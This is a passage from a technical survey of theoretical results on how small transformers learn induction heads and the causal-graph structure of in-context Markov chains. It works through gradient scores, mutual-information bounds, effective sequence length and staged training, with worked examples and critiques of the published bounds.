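Training starts from $A^{(1)} = 0$ and $A^{(2)} = \beta_0 I$, where $\beta_0$ is tiny. The second layer therefore attends almost evenly to the whole prompt, and the model predicts roughly the token frequencies $\hat\mu$. To first order in $\beta_0$, the prediction is

$$f(s') \approx \hat\mu(s') + \frac{\beta_0}{T} \sum_i \big(\mathbf 1[s_i = s'] - \hat\mu(s')\big) \sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,\mathbf 1[s_j = s_T].$$

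Increasing the attention weight $w_{ij}$ changes the prediction only if token $j$ equals the last token. In that case it raises the predicted probability of whatever token stands at position $i$. This lowers the loss if that token is a likely successor of $s_T$, and raises it if not. On a long prompt $\hat\mu$ is close to $\mu$, and averaging over sequences gives a reduction in loss of $\frac{\beta_0}{ST}\, g_{ij}$ per unit of $w_{ij}$, where

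$$g_{ij} = \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s'\mid s)}{\mu(s')}\, P(s_j = s,\, s_i = s')\Big] - 1 .$$

The ratio $\pi(s'\mid s)/\mu(s')$ measures how much more common $s'$ is after $s$ than in general. The score $g_{ij}$ is the average of this ratio over the pairs of tokens that occur at positions $j$ and $i$, minus one. It is high when those pairs look like parent and child under the sequence's kernel. The network is not given the kernel, but the gradient still depends on it through the target, because $s_T$ and $s_{T+1}$ are always a parent–child pair from the same kernel as the rest of the prompt.

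At the true parent $p(i)$, the joint probability in the formula is $\mu(s)\,\pi(s'\mid s)$, so

$$g_{i,p(i)} = \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\mu(s)\,\pi(s'\mid s)^2}{\mu(s')}\Big] - 1 .$$

This is exactly the chi-squared mutual information between the token and its parent, computed for each fixed kernel and then averaged over kernels.

At any other position, $g_{ij}$ is not a mutual information, but it has a bound in terms of two of them. Fix a kernel and write $r = \pi(s'\mid s)/\mu(s')$ and $q = P(s_j=s, s_i=s')/(\mu(s)\mu(s'))$. The score is then the average of the product $rq$ under the weights $\mu(s)\mu(s')$, minus one. Since $rq \le \tfrac12(r^2+q^2)$, a simple relative of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

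$$g_{ij} \le \tfrac12\, I_{\chi^2}(s_i; s_{p(i)} \mid \pi) + \tfrac12\, I_{\chi^2}(s_i; s_j \mid \pi).$$

If an earlier position $j$ is in the same tree as $i$, the path from $j$ to $i$ passes through the parent of $i$. By the data processing inequality, the second term is therefore at most as large as the first, and $g_{ij}$ cannot exceed $g_{i,p(i)}$. Positions in different trees are independent once the kernel is fixed, so their score is zero. If $i$ is a root, its score with every earlier position is also zero.

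Gradient descent updates the attention scores $A^{(1)}_{ij}$, not the weights directly. Because of the softmax, the update to $A^{(1)}_{ij}$ is a multiple of $w_{ij}\,(g_{ij} - \bar g_i)$, where $\bar g_i$ is the average of $g_{il}$ under the current attention weights. A score grows when its $g_{ij}$ is above this average and shrinks when it is below. The parent's score starts equal to the others and has the largest $g$, so it becomes the largest score after the first step and remains so.

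### A two-token example

A two-token chain that keeps its state with probability 0.9 has a uniform stationary distribution, and two tokens $n$ steps apart agree with probability $(1+0.8^n)/2$. Substituting this probability into the formula gives $g = 0.8^{\,n+1}$ at lag $n$. For a chain that switches state with probability 0.9, the same expressions hold with $-0.8$ in place of $0.8$.

| Lag | 0 (the token itself) | 1 (the parent) | 2 | 3 |
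|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared information, either chain | 1 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| $g$ for the chain that mostly stays | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.512 | 0.41 |
| $g$ for the chain that mostly switches | −0.8 | 0.64 | −0.512 | 0.41 |
| $g$ averaged over both chains | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.41 |

At lag 2 the bound above gives $(0.64+0.41)/2 \approx 0.525$, slightly above the actual value of 0.512. The score falls more slowly with distance than the mutual information does, so the gap between the parent's score and the next highest is smaller than the mutual information values would imply.

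A position can also attend to itself (lag 0), and for the chain that mostly stays, the self-score of 0.8 exceeds the parent's 0.64. If every kernel in the prior were like this, the first layer would learn to attend to the current token, and the second layer would find copies of $s_T$ and predict $s_T$ again. That is a decent guess for such a chain, but it isn't an estimate of the kernel. In general, the self-score is the sum of $\pi(s\mid s)$ over all states $s$, minus one, averaged over the prior. Nichani and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every transition probability has mean $1/S$, which makes the average exactly zero. The data processing argument can't rule out attending to the current token, because no parent can be as informative about a token as the token itself.

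A prior that picks one of the two chains with equal probability satisfies the assumption, so the last row of the table applies. The even lags cancel, which explains the preference for odd lags that Edelman and colleagues saw in their two-state experiments. For position 4 of such a chain, attention starts at 1/4 on each of four positions, and the average score is 0.26. Up to a common factor, the first step raises the parent's attention score by 0.094 and the lag-3 score by 0.037, and lowers each of the other two by 0.066.

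### A comparison with the Chow–Liu algorithm

The Chow–Liu algorithm, published in 1968, solves a similar problem. It recovers a tree of dependencies from independent samples of one distribution. *A Large-Deviation Analysis of the Maximum-Likelihood Learning of Markov Tree Structures* (2009) describes how the algorithm estimates the mutual information between every pair of variables and then finds the spanning tree with the largest total. If arrows can only run forward in a known order, this amounts to choosing, for each position, the earlier position with the highest mutual information. Nichani and colleagues point out that gradient descent on the first layer of their transformer mimics this special case.

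However, Chow–Liu needs many samples from the same distribution, whereas here every sequence has a new kernel. Suppose someone ran Chow–Liu on an equal mix of sequences from the two chains above. Neighbouring tokens agree 90% of the time in half of the sequences and 10% in the other half, so overall they agree half the time and look independent. Tokens two steps apart agree 82% of the time under either kernel, so the algorithm would link each token to its grandparent and miss every true arrow. The gradient avoids this error because it compares each pair of tokens with a target pair from the same sequence before averaging over sequences.

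*Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu* (Bhattacharyya, Price and Gayen, 2020) shows that if $n$ variables form a tree, about $S^3 n/\varepsilon$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for Chow–Liu to find a tree that can fit their distribution to within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$, with constant probability. Recovering the exact tree is a stricter goal. *Optimal Rates for Learning Hidden Tree Structures* (Nikolakakis, 2019) finds that the number of samples needed for exact recovery scales with the inverse square of an information threshold, which measures how clearly the true tree stands out from other trees.

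The transformer proof has a similar inverse-square dependence on the parent's lead, but for the prompt length $T$. For a chain, replacing $\hat\mu$ with $\mu$ in the derivation introduces an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, which must be smaller than the lead.

### Two stages of training

The proof analyzes training in two stages. In the first, gradient descent changes only $A^{(1)}$, and the attention on each parent grows until it is within $O(1/T)$ of one. Attention from the roots stays close to uniform because their scores are all nearly zero. For small enough $\beta_0$, this stage takes on the order of $T^2 \log T/(\eta_1\beta_0)$ steps, where $\eta_1$ is the learning rate.

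In the second stage, only $A^{(2)}$ changes. The prior treats all tokens alike, so the gradient keeps $A^{(2)}$ a multiple of the identity plus a constant. The constant adds the same amount to every score and cancels in the softmax, leaving one number, $\beta$, that sets how sharply the model attends to matches. The gradient with respect to $\beta$ is again approximately an information measure: a divergence between the rows of the kernel and the stationary distribution, built from a convex function that depends on $\beta$. This divergence is positive whenever the rows differ from the stationary distribution, so $\beta$ keeps growing.

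Theorem 1 combines the two stages. Let $L^*$ be the entropy that no predictor can remove, and let $\gamma$ be a constant such that every transition probability exceeds $\gamma/S$. If the effective sequence length $T_{\text{eff}}$, defined below, is at least some polynomial in $1/\gamma$ and $S$, then suitable learning rates and numbers of steps exist for which

$$L(\hat\theta) - L^* \lesssim \frac{\log T}{T_{\text{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_{i,p(i)} \ge 1 - O(1/T)$$

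for every position with a parent, where $c$ is a positive constant.

The second half of this result is much stronger than the first. The exponent $c\gamma$ is $\gamma/24$ in the full proof, and $\gamma$ is just under 0.2 in the two-token example, so the exponent is about 1/120. Halving the bound would take a prompt roughly $10^{36}$ times as long, even ignoring the logarithm. The excess loss of a count estimator normally falls about as fast as $1/T$, so the theorem shows that the loss converges but gives no realistic rate.

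Most of the weakness comes from the second stage. The proof can follow $\beta$ only until $e^\beta$ reaches about $T_{\text{eff}}^{1/12}$, because beyond that point random variation between prompts could outweigh the gradient. Ignoring constants, this limit is 1.8 for a chain of 1,000 tokens, so a matching position has less than twice the weight of one that doesn't match. That is far from exact counting, and a ratio of ten would require $10^{12}$ tokens. Nothing suggests that real training stops there. The guarantee for the first layer, which recovers the graph, does not have this weakness.

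### Unseen kernels

Theorem 2 covers kernels that the prior might never produce, as long as the graph is the same as in training. Suppose a fixed kernel's transition probabilities are all at least $\gamma/S$. Then, with probability at least 0.99 over the prompt, every probability the trained model predicts is within about $\log T/T_{\text{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}$ of the true one.

This works because the trained weights contain the graph and a rule for matching tokens, but no information about particular kernels. The reduced model therefore can't exploit a prior whose rows are related. Under the prior with two chains, a predictor that uses the prior needs only to infer whether the sequence mostly stays or mostly switches, and every transition in the prompt helps with that, but the reduced model uses only the transitions out of the last token.

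Larger transformers do learn such relations. Feder and Urbanke trained eight-layer models on chains over 64 tokens in which every row was a reshaped version of one base distribution, which was unknown and different for each sequence. They then tested predictions made right after a token's first appearance, when there were no transitions out of it to count. The models stayed within 0.015 bits of the Bayes-optimal predictor. The reduced model would fall back on roughly the token frequencies, and in one of these tests, after 64 tokens, a predictor based on those frequencies was 0.21 bits worse than the Bayes-optimal one.

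### Effective sequence length

A long prompt can contain little evidence. In a star, position 1 is the parent of every other position except the last. If its token is A, every child is a draw from the row of A. The prompt then contains hundreds of observations of that row and none of any other, so counting can't help if the last token is B.

Nichani and colleagues capture this with the leaves of the trees, which are positions that have no children. If $L_{\max}$ is the largest number of leaves in any one tree, the effective sequence length is

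$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{T}{L_{\max}} .$$

A chain has one leaf, so its effective length is $T$. A list of input–output pairs consists of many small trees with one leaf each, so its effective length is also $T$. A star with 1,000 positions has 998 leaves and an effective length of about 1, so Theorem 1 gives no useful guarantee for a star, however long the prompt is.

This definition is a simplification of a more precise one. The dependence between two tokens shrinks by a factor of at most $\lambda < 1$ for each arrow between them, so the proof measures the information in a prompt by

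$$T_{\text{eff}}(\lambda) = \frac{T^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lambda^{d(i,j)}},$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the number of arrows on the path between $i$ and $j$ in either direction, and unconnected positions contribute nothing. With $\lambda = 0.8$, a chain of 1,000 tokens is worth about 111 independent observations. A star of any size is worth about 1.6. (The published inequality $T_{\text{eff}}(\lambda) \ge (1-\lambda)\,T_{\text{eff}}$ would give the chain at least 200. It is too strong by a factor of up to two because it overlooks that a chain extends in both directions from each position, but the constants in the theorems can absorb this.)

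Counting leaves can also greatly underestimate the number of useful observations. In a tree where every non-leaf token has two children, about half the tokens are leaves and $T_{\text{eff}}$ is about 2. But if $\lambda$ is below about 0.71, distant branches are so weakly related that the sum in the formula grows only in proportion to $T$, and the number of useful observations grows with the prompt's length.

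### What the assumptions exclude

The theorem requires every transition probability to exceed $\gamma/S$ for every kernel in the prior. This excludes deterministic cycles, in which several positions can be as informative as the parent. It also excludes an example of the task that Nichani and colleagues give, learning a deterministic function from input–output pairs, because most of its transition probabilities are zero. The theorem covers only noisy versions of that example.

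The usual Dirichlet prior doesn't strictly meet the conditions either, since it can produce probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Nichani and colleagues note that a Dirichlet kernel satisfies them with probability 0.99 for some constant $\gamma$, but $\gamma$ can be tiny. For 10 tokens and a flat prior, the lower bound on transitions alone limits $\gamma$ to about 0.0001 at most, and most of the experiments used a prior with even more lopsided rows.

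The lower bound on the parent's lead is equally loose. In the two-token example, the proof guarantees a lead of $\gamma^3/(2S)$, which is 0.002, but the actual lead is 0.23. Even if the hidden constant were 1, keeping the approximation error below half the guaranteed lead would require an effective length of about a million. The same calculation with the actual lead gives about 75.

In experiments, far less was enough. Nichani and colleagues trained models on 20 random graphs, each with 20 positions and three possible tokens. Each position was a root with probability 1/2 and otherwise had a parent chosen uniformly at random from the earlier positions. Averaged over the graphs, the first layer put 84% of its attention on the true parent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A more standard transformer with feed-forward layers and random 30-dimensional embeddings also developed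 attention close to the graph. The main difference was that roots in the random graph tended to attend to the first token instead of spreading their attention evenly.

Training in stages is a larger departure from practice. The theorem also initialises $A^{(2)}$ at a small multiple of the identity, so the second layer slightly favours matching tokens from the start. Without this bias, the first layer would have no gradient, and the model would start on the plateau that Gibson and colleagues analysed for first-order chains. The proof therefore explains how the first layer learns the graph once matching has begun, but not how matching begins. The full models in the experiments started from zero, trained all their weights together, and reached the same solution.

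A later paper, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analyses training without stages in a narrower setting. The three numbers that make up the induction head in its model start at zero and change together, and the paper proves bounds on the time until each exceeds 1/2. The task is to match items with labels and involves no unknown graph. The input vectors are orthogonal, and training follows gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps.

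*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves a guarantee of the same form for first-order chains in a more realistic architecture, with relative positions and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard length. The model learns one score per lag and one number for the sharpness of the second layer, while the feed-forward part is correct from the start. The proof keeps the two stages but omits layer normalisation from the first, and it still assumes positive transitions and a constant mean.

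Both guarantees for Markov data use the population loss, so neither gives the number of training sequences needed. *Learning and Transferring Sparse Contextual Bigrams with Linear Transformers* (2024) proves convergence from a finite sample for a one-layer linear transformer. In its task, the last token determines which earlier positions matter, but all sequences share one transition matrix, so the model can store the matrix in its weights instead of estimating it from the prompt. In the paper's experiments, a regularised method succeeded, but ordinary stochastic gradient descent failed with small batches because its gradients were too noisy, a problem that does not arise with the population loss because it is an exact average.

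Two other restrictions are that the graph is the same for every sequence and that no position has more than one parent. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the parents change from one sequence to the next, so the network has to infer them from the prompt. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) allows several parents per position and any f-divergence, but trains on an information measure instead of the prediction loss. With several parents, different attention heads have to learn to attend to different positions. The single-head argument doesn't explain why they would, because heads that start from the same weights receive the same gradient. Nichani and colleagues had to start their multi-parent experiments from small random weights to break this symmetry.

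## Several parents at fixed distances

When a token has several parents, the network has to determine how many earlier tokens to use as well as which ones. In 2024, Chen and colleagues analysed this problem for chains whose parents are at the same few lags throughout the sequence. In their model, the attention heads only copy tokens, and a feed-forward layer between the two attention layers selects which copies to use. They prove that training makes this layer select a single set of lags, the one with the highest information score. That set can differ from the true parents' lags, no matter how long the prompt is.

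### Copying, selecting and matching

Each head in the first layer outputs a weighted average of the previous $M$ tokens, with weights that depend only on the lag. The theorem assumes at least as many heads as lags, so that every lag can have its own head. Chen and colleagues append an empty position to the prompt to stand for the token to be predicted, so that the heads can collect its history too.

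The feed-forward layer has one trainable weight $c_R$ for every set $R$ of at most $D$ heads. Let $v_i^{(h)}$ be the output of head $h$ at position $i$, and let $T$ be the length of the prompt. The similarity between position $i$ and the appended position is

$$s_i = \sum_R p_R \prod_{h\in R} \big\langle v_i^{(h)},\, v_{T+1}^{(h)} \big\rangle, \qquad p_R = \frac{c_R^2}{\sum_{R'} c_{R'}^2}.$$

Every token is a one-hot vector. If head $h$ copies exactly the token at lag $h$, each inner product is 1 when the two copied tokens agree and 0 when they don't, so the product over $R$ is 1 only if they agree at every lag in $R$. The second attention layer multiplies each $s_i$ by a single trainable number $a$, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and uses those weights to average the tokens in the prompt.

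With the prompt A B C A B C C B B A B A A B and a window of three lags, the model skips the first three positions because they lack a full window. If all the weight is on the set $\{1,2\}$ and $a$ is large, the second layer attends to the unskipped positions that follow A B. These are positions 6 and 12, which contain C and A, so each of those letters gets probability 1/2. If all the weight is on $\{1\}$, the layer attends to the four unskipped positions that follow B, and the prediction becomes 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C.

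Chen and colleagues call this circuit a generalised induction head. It averages the tokens whose history matches the current history at one chosen set of lags, and uses the token frequencies if nothing matches. When the chosen set is the parent set, the circuit computes the count estimator.

The feed-forward layer is unusual in that it computes products of its inputs, with one output coordinate for each way of filling each set of lags with tokens. For three tokens, three lags and sets of up to two, that makes 37 coordinates. For 10 tokens, 20 lags and sets of up to three, it makes about 1.16 million, although only 1,351 weights are trainable. Chen and colleagues note that a large enough ordinary feed-forward network could represent the same function, but they leave open whether training would find it.

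### The modified chi-squared score

At the start of training, $a$ is close to zero, so the model again predicts roughly the token frequencies. Raising $p_R$ moves a little attention to the positions that match the final history on $R$. This lowers the loss if the tokens at those positions are more likely than usual to equal the next token.

To compute the average gain, write $u$ for the tokens at the lags in $R$ and $\mu$ for the stationary distribution under a given kernel. The final history is $u$ with probability $\mu(u)$. In a long prompt most positions are far from the end and nearly independent of it, so an earlier position has the same history with probability $\mu(u)$ again. Given a match, the two tokens that follow are independent draws from $\mu(\cdot\mid u)$. The gain is therefore proportional to

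$$\tilde I(R) = \mathbb E_\pi \sum_u \mu(u)^2 \Big( \sum_m \frac{\mu(m\mid u)^2}{\mu(m)} - 1 \Big).$$

This is the modified chi-squared mutual information. The ordinary version has $\mu(u)$ in place of $\mu(u)^2$. The bracketed term is large when the tokens that follow $u$ are distributed very differently from tokens in general. The extra factor $\mu(u)$ penalises large sets, because longer histories are rarer. If there are $d$ tokens and all histories on $R$ are equally common, the score is the ordinary information divided by $d^{|R|}$.

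A penalty is necessary because adding an irrelevant lag to the true parents leaves the ordinary mutual information unchanged. Every set that contains the parents therefore ties for the highest score. The modified score breaks the tie in favour of the parents because it penalises rare histories, and an extra lag splits each history into rarer ones. The same penalty also lowers the parents' own score.

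### Two kernels on two tokens

Let the tokens be 0 and 1 and the parents be at lags 1 and 2. Kernel A gives the next token the value 1 with these probabilities:

| Older parent (lag 2) | Newer parent (lag 1) | P(next = 1) | Stationary probability of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 7/16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1/16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 7/16 |

Kernel B gives 1 with probability 0.9 if the parents differ and 0.1 if they are equal. All four pairs are then equally common. The modified scores are:

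| Set of lags | Kernel A | Kernel B |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | **0.281** | 0 |
| {2} | 0.211 | 0 |
| {3}, not a parent | 0.146 | **0.205** |
| {1, 2}, the true parents | 0.246 | 0.160 |
| {1, 3} | 0.214 | 0.102 |
| {2, 3} | 0.179 | 0.102 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.202 | 0.131 |

Under kernel A, the newer parent alone beats the pair. The next token equals it with probability 7/8, which gives a signal of 0.5625, and each of its two values has probability 1/2, so the score is $0.5625/2 = 0.281$. For the pair, the signal is 0.64 when the parents agree and 0.16 when they differ, so the score is

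$$2\cdot\left(\tfrac{7}{16}\right)^2\cdot 0.64 + 2\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{16}\right)^2\cdot 0.16 = 0.246 .$$

The pair does carry more ordinary information, but only slightly (0.58 against 0.5625), and the penalty outweighs the difference.

A model trained on this score drops the older parent. After an older 0 and a newer 1, it predicts a 1 with probability 0.875, but the true probability is 0.7. Dropping the older parent increases the loss by 0.023 bits per prediction, averaged over all histories.

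Chen and colleagues justify the penalty statistically. Longer histories recur less often in a prompt, so a predictor that matches on them has fewer observations for each estimate. This trade-off depends on the length of the prompt, but the score does not. For kernel A, counting four histories instead of two adds an estimation error of roughly $1.4/T$ bits with suitable smoothing, which falls below 0.023 bits once the prompt has more than about 60 tokens. Beyond that length, using both parents is better, but the score still favours one. The penalty comes from the start of training, when attention is nearly even and a rare match can shift it only slightly.

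Kernel B shows why the score has to apply to sets. Each parent alone is independent of the next token, so its score is exactly zero, while the pair scores 0.16. Any method that ranks lags one at a time, such as the single-parent gradient argument, misses both parents.

Lag 3 still scores higher than the pair, at 0.205. Each token is the sum of its parents modulo 2, with a 10% chance of error. Adding the relations for the next token and the one before it cancels the token at lag 2, so the next token equals the one at lag 3 with probability 0.82. The ordinary information of lag 3 is lower than the pair's, 0.41 against 0.64, but it is divided by 2 instead of 4. The convergence theorem assumes a window longer than the largest parental lag, so lag 3 is always a candidate. A model that matches on lag 3 loses 0.21 bits per prediction, nearly half the entropy of the chain.

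These scores are for single kernels, whereas the definition averages over the prior. A prior that mixes kernel B with its mirror image, in which the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 are swapped, has the same scores as kernel B.

### When the best set is the parent set

Chen and colleagues give two conditions under which the highest-scoring set equals the true parents. Both require that all blocks of tokens as long as the largest parental lag are equally likely under the stationary distribution. The first condition is that there is only one parent. The second is that the number of parents is known and the feed-forward layer contains only sets of that size. All candidates then have the same penalty, and by the data processing inequality none carries more information than the true parents. With the size fixed at two and a window of three lags, the true pair scores highest under both kernels above,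 even though kernel A violates the uniformity assumption.

The first condition is sound because a history on a larger set is never more common than a single token, which has probability $1/d$, and no set is more informative than the parent.

The argument for the second has a gap. Chen and colleagues state that if blocks of that length are uniform, blocks of every other length are too. But a block one token longer contains a token together with all its parents, and if that block were uniform, the parents would carry no information about that token. Histories that span a longer window can therefore be unequally common, which gives sets of the same size different penalties.

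Changing kernel B's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.95 and 0.05 gives a counterexample if the window covers at least six lags. The true pair then scores 0.203, while the set $\{3,6\}$ scores 0.272. That set scores higher because the tokens at its two lags usually agree and their two most common histories recur more often than any history of the true parents. Fixing the set size therefore removes the bias toward small sets, but the score still favors sets whose histories repeat often.

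If the number of parents isn't fixed, the penalty grows quickly with the vocabulary. Under the uniformity assumption, a pair scores higher than a single lag only if it has more than $d$ times as much ordinary information. For example, if there are 10 tokens and the two parents completely determine the next token, the pair has information 9, the maximum, and a score of $9/100 = 0.09$. If the next token matches the older parent 40% of the time, that parent alone scores higher, with at least 0.10.

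### Three stages of training

The theorem covers gradient flow on the population loss for the last prediction. Chen and colleagues train one group of weights at a time and keep the others fixed. (They argue informally that the analysis extends to a loss on every position, since most positions in a long sequence already have a long prompt before them.)

In stage I, only the feed-forward weights change. Their total $C = \sum_R c_R^2$ stays constant, and for the highest-scoring set $R^*$ and any other set $R$,

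$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{c_{R^*}^2}{c_R^2} \approx \frac{4a}{C}\big(\tilde I(R^*) - \tilde I(R)\big).$$

The ratio grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on the information gap $\Delta$ between $R^*$ and the runner-up. The share of all other sets satisfies

$$1-p_{R^*}(t) \le \big(1-p_{R^*}(0)\big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{a\,p_{R^*}(0)\,\Delta}{2C}\,t\Big),$$

and it falls below $1/T$ after a time of order $C\log T/(a\Delta)$.

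Stage II trains the heads. For each head $h$ in $R^*$, the proof compares the gain from attending to lag $h$ with the gain from attending to any other lag $i$. The gain for lag $h$ is $2\tilde I(R^*)$. The gain for lag $i$ is at most $\tilde I(R^*)$ plus the score of the set with $h$ replaced by $i$, by the same inequality as in the single-parent proof. The gain for lag $h$ is therefore larger by at least $\Delta$, so each head in $R^*$ concentrates on its own lag, and its attention to other lags shrinks in inverse proportion to time. Heads outside $R^*$ hardly change, because the feed-forward layer no longer uses their output.

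Stage III trains only $a$. At first $a$ grows faster and faster, because each increase moves more attention to the matches and strengthens the gradient. Once the matches receive most of the attention, growth slows sharply. The theorem gives a late rate of order $1/a$, which would make $a$ grow like the square root of time, but Chen and colleagues describe the growth as logarithmic. A short calculation supports logarithmic growth. The attention left on non-matching positions is proportional to $e^{-a}$, and on a long prompt the excess loss it causes is proportional to the square of that attention. The gradient is therefore of order $e^{-2a}$, and $a$ grows like half the logarithm of time.

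The proof tracks $a$ only up to $(\log T)/8$. At that value, in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a matching position has about 2.4 times the weight of a non-matching one. With three tokens and two parents, about one position in nine matches, so the matches receive only 23% of the attention. The remaining attention pulls the prediction towards the token frequencies, which acts as a kind of smoothing.

The trained model differs from the generalised induction head on $R^*$ by at most a constant times $T^{-1/8}$. Halving this bound takes a prompt 256 times as long, which is slow but still a far better rate than in the single-parent theorem. However, the bound measures distance from the generalised induction head, not from the true kernel, so if $R^*$ is the wrong set, the model converges to the wrong predictor.

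The theorem also needs long prompts. Let $\gamma$ be a lower bound on every transition probability, $r$ the largest parental lag, and $\lambda<1$ a bound on how slowly the chain forgets its past. The first two stages require $T$ to be at least of order

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2\,(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^{\,r+2}},$$

and the third has a stricter condition. For kernel A, where $\Delta$ is 0.035, this is about 50 million tokens even if the hidden constant is 1. The exponent contains the largest lag instead of the number of parents, so moving one of the two parents from lag 2 to lag 10 would multiply the requirement by $10^8$ if nothing else changed.

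*What One Cannot, Two Can* constructs induction heads for chains of any order, but its training guarantee covers only first-order chains.

### Training in stages, tested

Chen and colleagues ran the three stages on chains over three tokens with parents at lags 1 and 2. The model had three heads, a window of three lags and sets of at most two lags, giving seven candidate sets including the empty one. They sampled 10,000 chains of 100 tokens and held out 1,000 for validation. The three stages took 2,000, 50,000 and 5,000 epochs.

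The outcome matched the theory. The set $\{1,2\}$ quickly dominated the feed-forward layer, the first two heads concentrated on lags 1 and 2, and the third head stayed near its starting point. In the last stage, $a$ rose quickly and then slowly.

The researchers chose a prior for which the highest-scoring set is the parent set, so the experiment confirms that training finds this set but doesn't test what happens when the two sets differ. The prior, a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.01, produces nearly deterministic rows. These rows violate the theorem's lower bound on transition probabilities for any useful $\gamma$, so the mechanism works in at least one case well outside the theorem's assumptions.

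The trained model also worked on other priors and prompt lengths. Chen and colleagues tested it on prompts of 10 to 1,000 tokens, using Dirichlet priors with parameters 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and keeping the parents at the same lags. The loss generally fell as prompts grew longer. With parameter 0.2, it rose slightly just beyond the training length of 100 and then fell again.

### Heads that start at their own lags

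The theorem does not explain how heads divide the lags among themselves, because each head starts out assigned to one. Head $h$ begins with a higher attention score at lag $h$ than at any other lag, by a margin of at least

$$\Delta w = \log(M-1) - \log\Big[\Big(1+\frac{\Delta}{14\,\tilde I(R^*)}\Big)^{1/(2H)} - 1\Big],$$

where $H$ is the number of heads. Chen and colleagues describe this as slightly breaking the symmetry between heads. With three heads and three lags, the formula requires every head to put at least 98.9% of its attention on its own lag before training begins, and that is for the largest possible information gap. For kernel A it requires 99.85%. Stage II only has to remove the last percent or so.

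The proof needs the margin because Stage I compares sets of lags, but the feed-forward layer receives only the heads' outputs. If the heads mixed several lags together, the feed-forward weights would no longer correspond to specific sets of lags, and the scores above would not describe the gradient.

In the experiments, each head started with less of its attention on its own lag than the theorem requires. The share was about 91% in the staged run and only about 57% in a fuller model that Chen and colleagues trained with all weights changing together. The fuller model also had trainable query, key and value matrices in the first layer and a more standard form of normalisation.

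In joint training, the wrong set $\{2,3\}$ dominated at first, but the true set $\{1,2\}$ later overtook it and the loss dropped sharply. The true set ended with a share of about 0.6 instead of nearly 1. Two other sets kept about 0.2 each, so a position that matched only on one of those sets still received some extra attention. The heads still specialised as in the theory. The query and key matrices stayed near zero, so attention in the first layer depended mainly on position, and the value matrix became a multiple of the identity, so the heads copied tokens unchanged.

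Chen and colleagues predicted that the three stages would appear by themselves in joint training, because the feed-forward weights converge exponentially fast, the heads polynomially and $a$ only logarithmically. The run supports the predicted end result more than the predicted order of events. A wrong set led early, which does not match stage I. Blurred copies are a plausible cause, though one run cannot establish that. The recovery is still encouraging, because joint training keeps the choice of lags open while matching improves, and the gradient no longer has to follow the modified score once attention is far from even. The staged schedule freezes that choice before the second layer has learned to match sharply, which would make the errors for kernels A and B permanent. Whether joint training would recover the parents for either kernel is untested.

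Varre and colleagues, who study stepwise learning, point out that the staged schedule and the initial assignment of heads remove it. Without such an assignment, both heads in their trigram experiment first learned to attend to lag 1. Chen and colleagues avoid that duplication by including one head for every lag in the window and assigning each head its lag at initialization. This is feasible when the parents are at fixed lags within a short window, but no assignment of heads to lags can work on an irregular graph.

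## Directed acyclic graphs with several parents per token

On an irregular graph, the distance to each parent changes from one position to the next, so training must determine which head attends to which parent. In 2024, Nichani and colleagues found that ordinary training on the prediction loss can do this, but they did not prove it. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues proved convergence for such graphs by replacing the prediction loss with an objective that gives each head its own target. Their convergence proof is sound, but on some graphs the target trains a head to attend to the wrong token.

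### One head for each parent

In the task of Nichani and colleagues, every position is either a root, with a uniformly random token, or has exactly $k$ parents. Their construction puts $k$ heads in the first layer. Head 1 copies each position's oldest parent, head 2 the next oldest, and so on. At the last position of the prompt, the heads copy the parents of the token to be predicted instead of the last token's own, because the second layer compares every other position with this one.

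The second layer gives each position a score of $\beta$ times the number of copied parents that agree with those at the last position. Partial matches therefore get some attention, whereas the products in the model of Chen and colleagues rule them out. If all histories over $S$ tokens are equally common, the full matches receive a share of

$$\Big(\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+S-1}\Big)^{k}$$

of the attention. With 10 tokens and $\beta=5$, that is 89% for two parents and 84% for three, and it approaches 100% as $\beta$ grows. The construction then computes the count estimator with one false observation, because the last position always matches itself. The false observation hardly matters if the history has occurred many times. If it has never occurred, a very sharp second layer just repeats the last token.

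The researchers trained two-layer disentangled transformers with $k$ heads per layer on three graphs. Two were chains of order 2 and order 3. In the third, the parents of position $i$ were $i-1$ and $\lfloor (i-1)/2 \rfloor$, so position 9 depended on positions 8 and 4, and position 15 on positions 14 and 7. In all three cases, each first-layer head learned one parent for every position. In the third graph, one head learned the parent $\lfloor (i-1)/2 \rfloor$ even though its lag changes with $i$.

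### How prediction training separates the heads

Because heads that start identical stay identical during training, Nichani and colleagues gave them small random initial differences, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01. They left open how training turns these differences into a complete division of labour among the heads.

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) later answered much of this for a simpler task in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*. They trained one-layer transformers on chains in which the next token depends on the previous 12. Those 12 lags form three groups of four, and a fixed matrix determines each group's influence. The matrices are the same for every sequence, so the model can store them in its weights and doesn't need to estimate a kernel from the prompt.

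All three heads first attended to the most influential group. One head then moved to the second group, and eventually each head attended to a different group. When the attention weights started at exactly zero, the model learned one pattern and never progressed. When all groups had equal influence, random differences determined which one the model learned first, and it then learned the other two together. This resembles what Varre and colleagues saw with two heads on trigram data.

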